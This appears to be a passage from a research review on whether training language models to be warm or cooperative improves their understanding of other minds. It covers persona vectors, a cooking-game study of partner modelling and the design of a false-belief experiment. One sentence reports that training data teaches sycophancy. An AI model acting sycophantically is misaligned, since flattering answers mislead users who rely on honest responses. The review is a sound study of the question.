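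Researchers can also adjust a model's character without retraining it, by using *persona vectors*. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they record a model's internal activity while it gives answers that show a trait, such as warmth, and answers that do not. The persona vector v is the difference between the two averages. As the model writes, researchers can then change its internal activity h to

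h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers can also use such vectors to examine training data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) did this and found that the examples a model learns to imitate were, on average, about as sycophantic as the comparisons developers use to teach it which answers people prefer.

Researchers could use a persona vector to raise and lower a single model's warmth, and give the model a false belief test at each setting. If its scores changed, they would still need to check what else the vector had altered, since warm answers may also be more informal or less careful.

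### Cooperating with unfamiliar partners

An agent can cooperate without talking warmly. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks, not language models, to play a cooking game in which the agent and a partner shared a reward for each soup they served. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup, and the agent could decide which of these jobs its partner did. No part of the agent was designed specifically to keep track of other agents.

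The researchers then paired the agents with new partners, most of whom had combinations of speeds not used in training. Agents trained with varied partners served more soup than those trained with only one, and were better at giving each partner the job that partner was faster at. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths, the agents adjusted. A simple statistical method could also recover the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and it became more accurate as the game went on.

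One comparison bears on whether a cooperative disposition is enough to produce social intelligence. Some agents trained with the same variety of partners and for the same shared reward, but could not choose their partner's job. Their memories contained much less information about the partner's speeds than those of agents that could choose, and even less than those of agents trained with a single partner. They had just as much reason to cooperate but less use for knowing what their partner was good at. They may also have seen less of how their partner performed each job, which could explain part of the difference.

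This fits direct selection better than the by-product hypothesis. Agents learned most about their partners when that knowledge earned them a larger reward, as Humphrey would have expected. The skill was also narrow, because how fast a partner works is not a belief or a desire, and an agent can learn it by watching how often the partner moves.

### What a decisive experiment would need

To test whether training for friendliness improves social skill as a by-product, an experiment has to train a model only to be friendly or cooperative, check that its general ability stays the same, and measure how well it understands others. None of the main studies does all three.

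| Study | Trains friendliness or cooperation alone? | Checks general ability? | Measures understanding of others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trott and colleagues | No, compares tuned and base models | No | Yes, false beliefs |
| Shapira and colleagues | No, compares whole post-training | Partly, through lotteries | Yes, predictions of people's choices |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes, warmth | Yes | No, factual accuracy |
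| Mon-Williams and colleagues | No, the reward also favours judging partners well | No, but compares agents of similar design | Partly, partners' speeds |

Most of the models and tests needed for such an experiment already exist. Researchers could test the warm, cold and original models from Ibrahim and colleagues on the false belief passages from Trott and colleagues and the games from Shapira and colleagues. They could also test the models from *Open Character Training* (2025), which trained three models to adopt 11 characters, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one, with little or no effect on general ability.

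The false belief test would need more passages to detect small differences between models. If two versions of a model each answer about 75% of 192 separate passages correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more. Detecting a gap of 3 points would take more than 3,000 passages. Giving both versions the same passages would reduce this number, but writing the passages as variations on a few basic stories, as Trott and colleagues did with 12, would increase it.

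Half of the passages should have a kind or responsible act as the correct answer and half should not, so that a model cannot score well by always choosing the kind or responsible act. Each passage should appear both as a sentence to complete and as a question. If the warm models did better only on the questions, that would probably be because warmth had made them more willing to answer. If they did better in both formats and on both kinds of passage, and the cold models did not, that would be good evidence that training for friendliness had improved the warm models' understanding of other minds.
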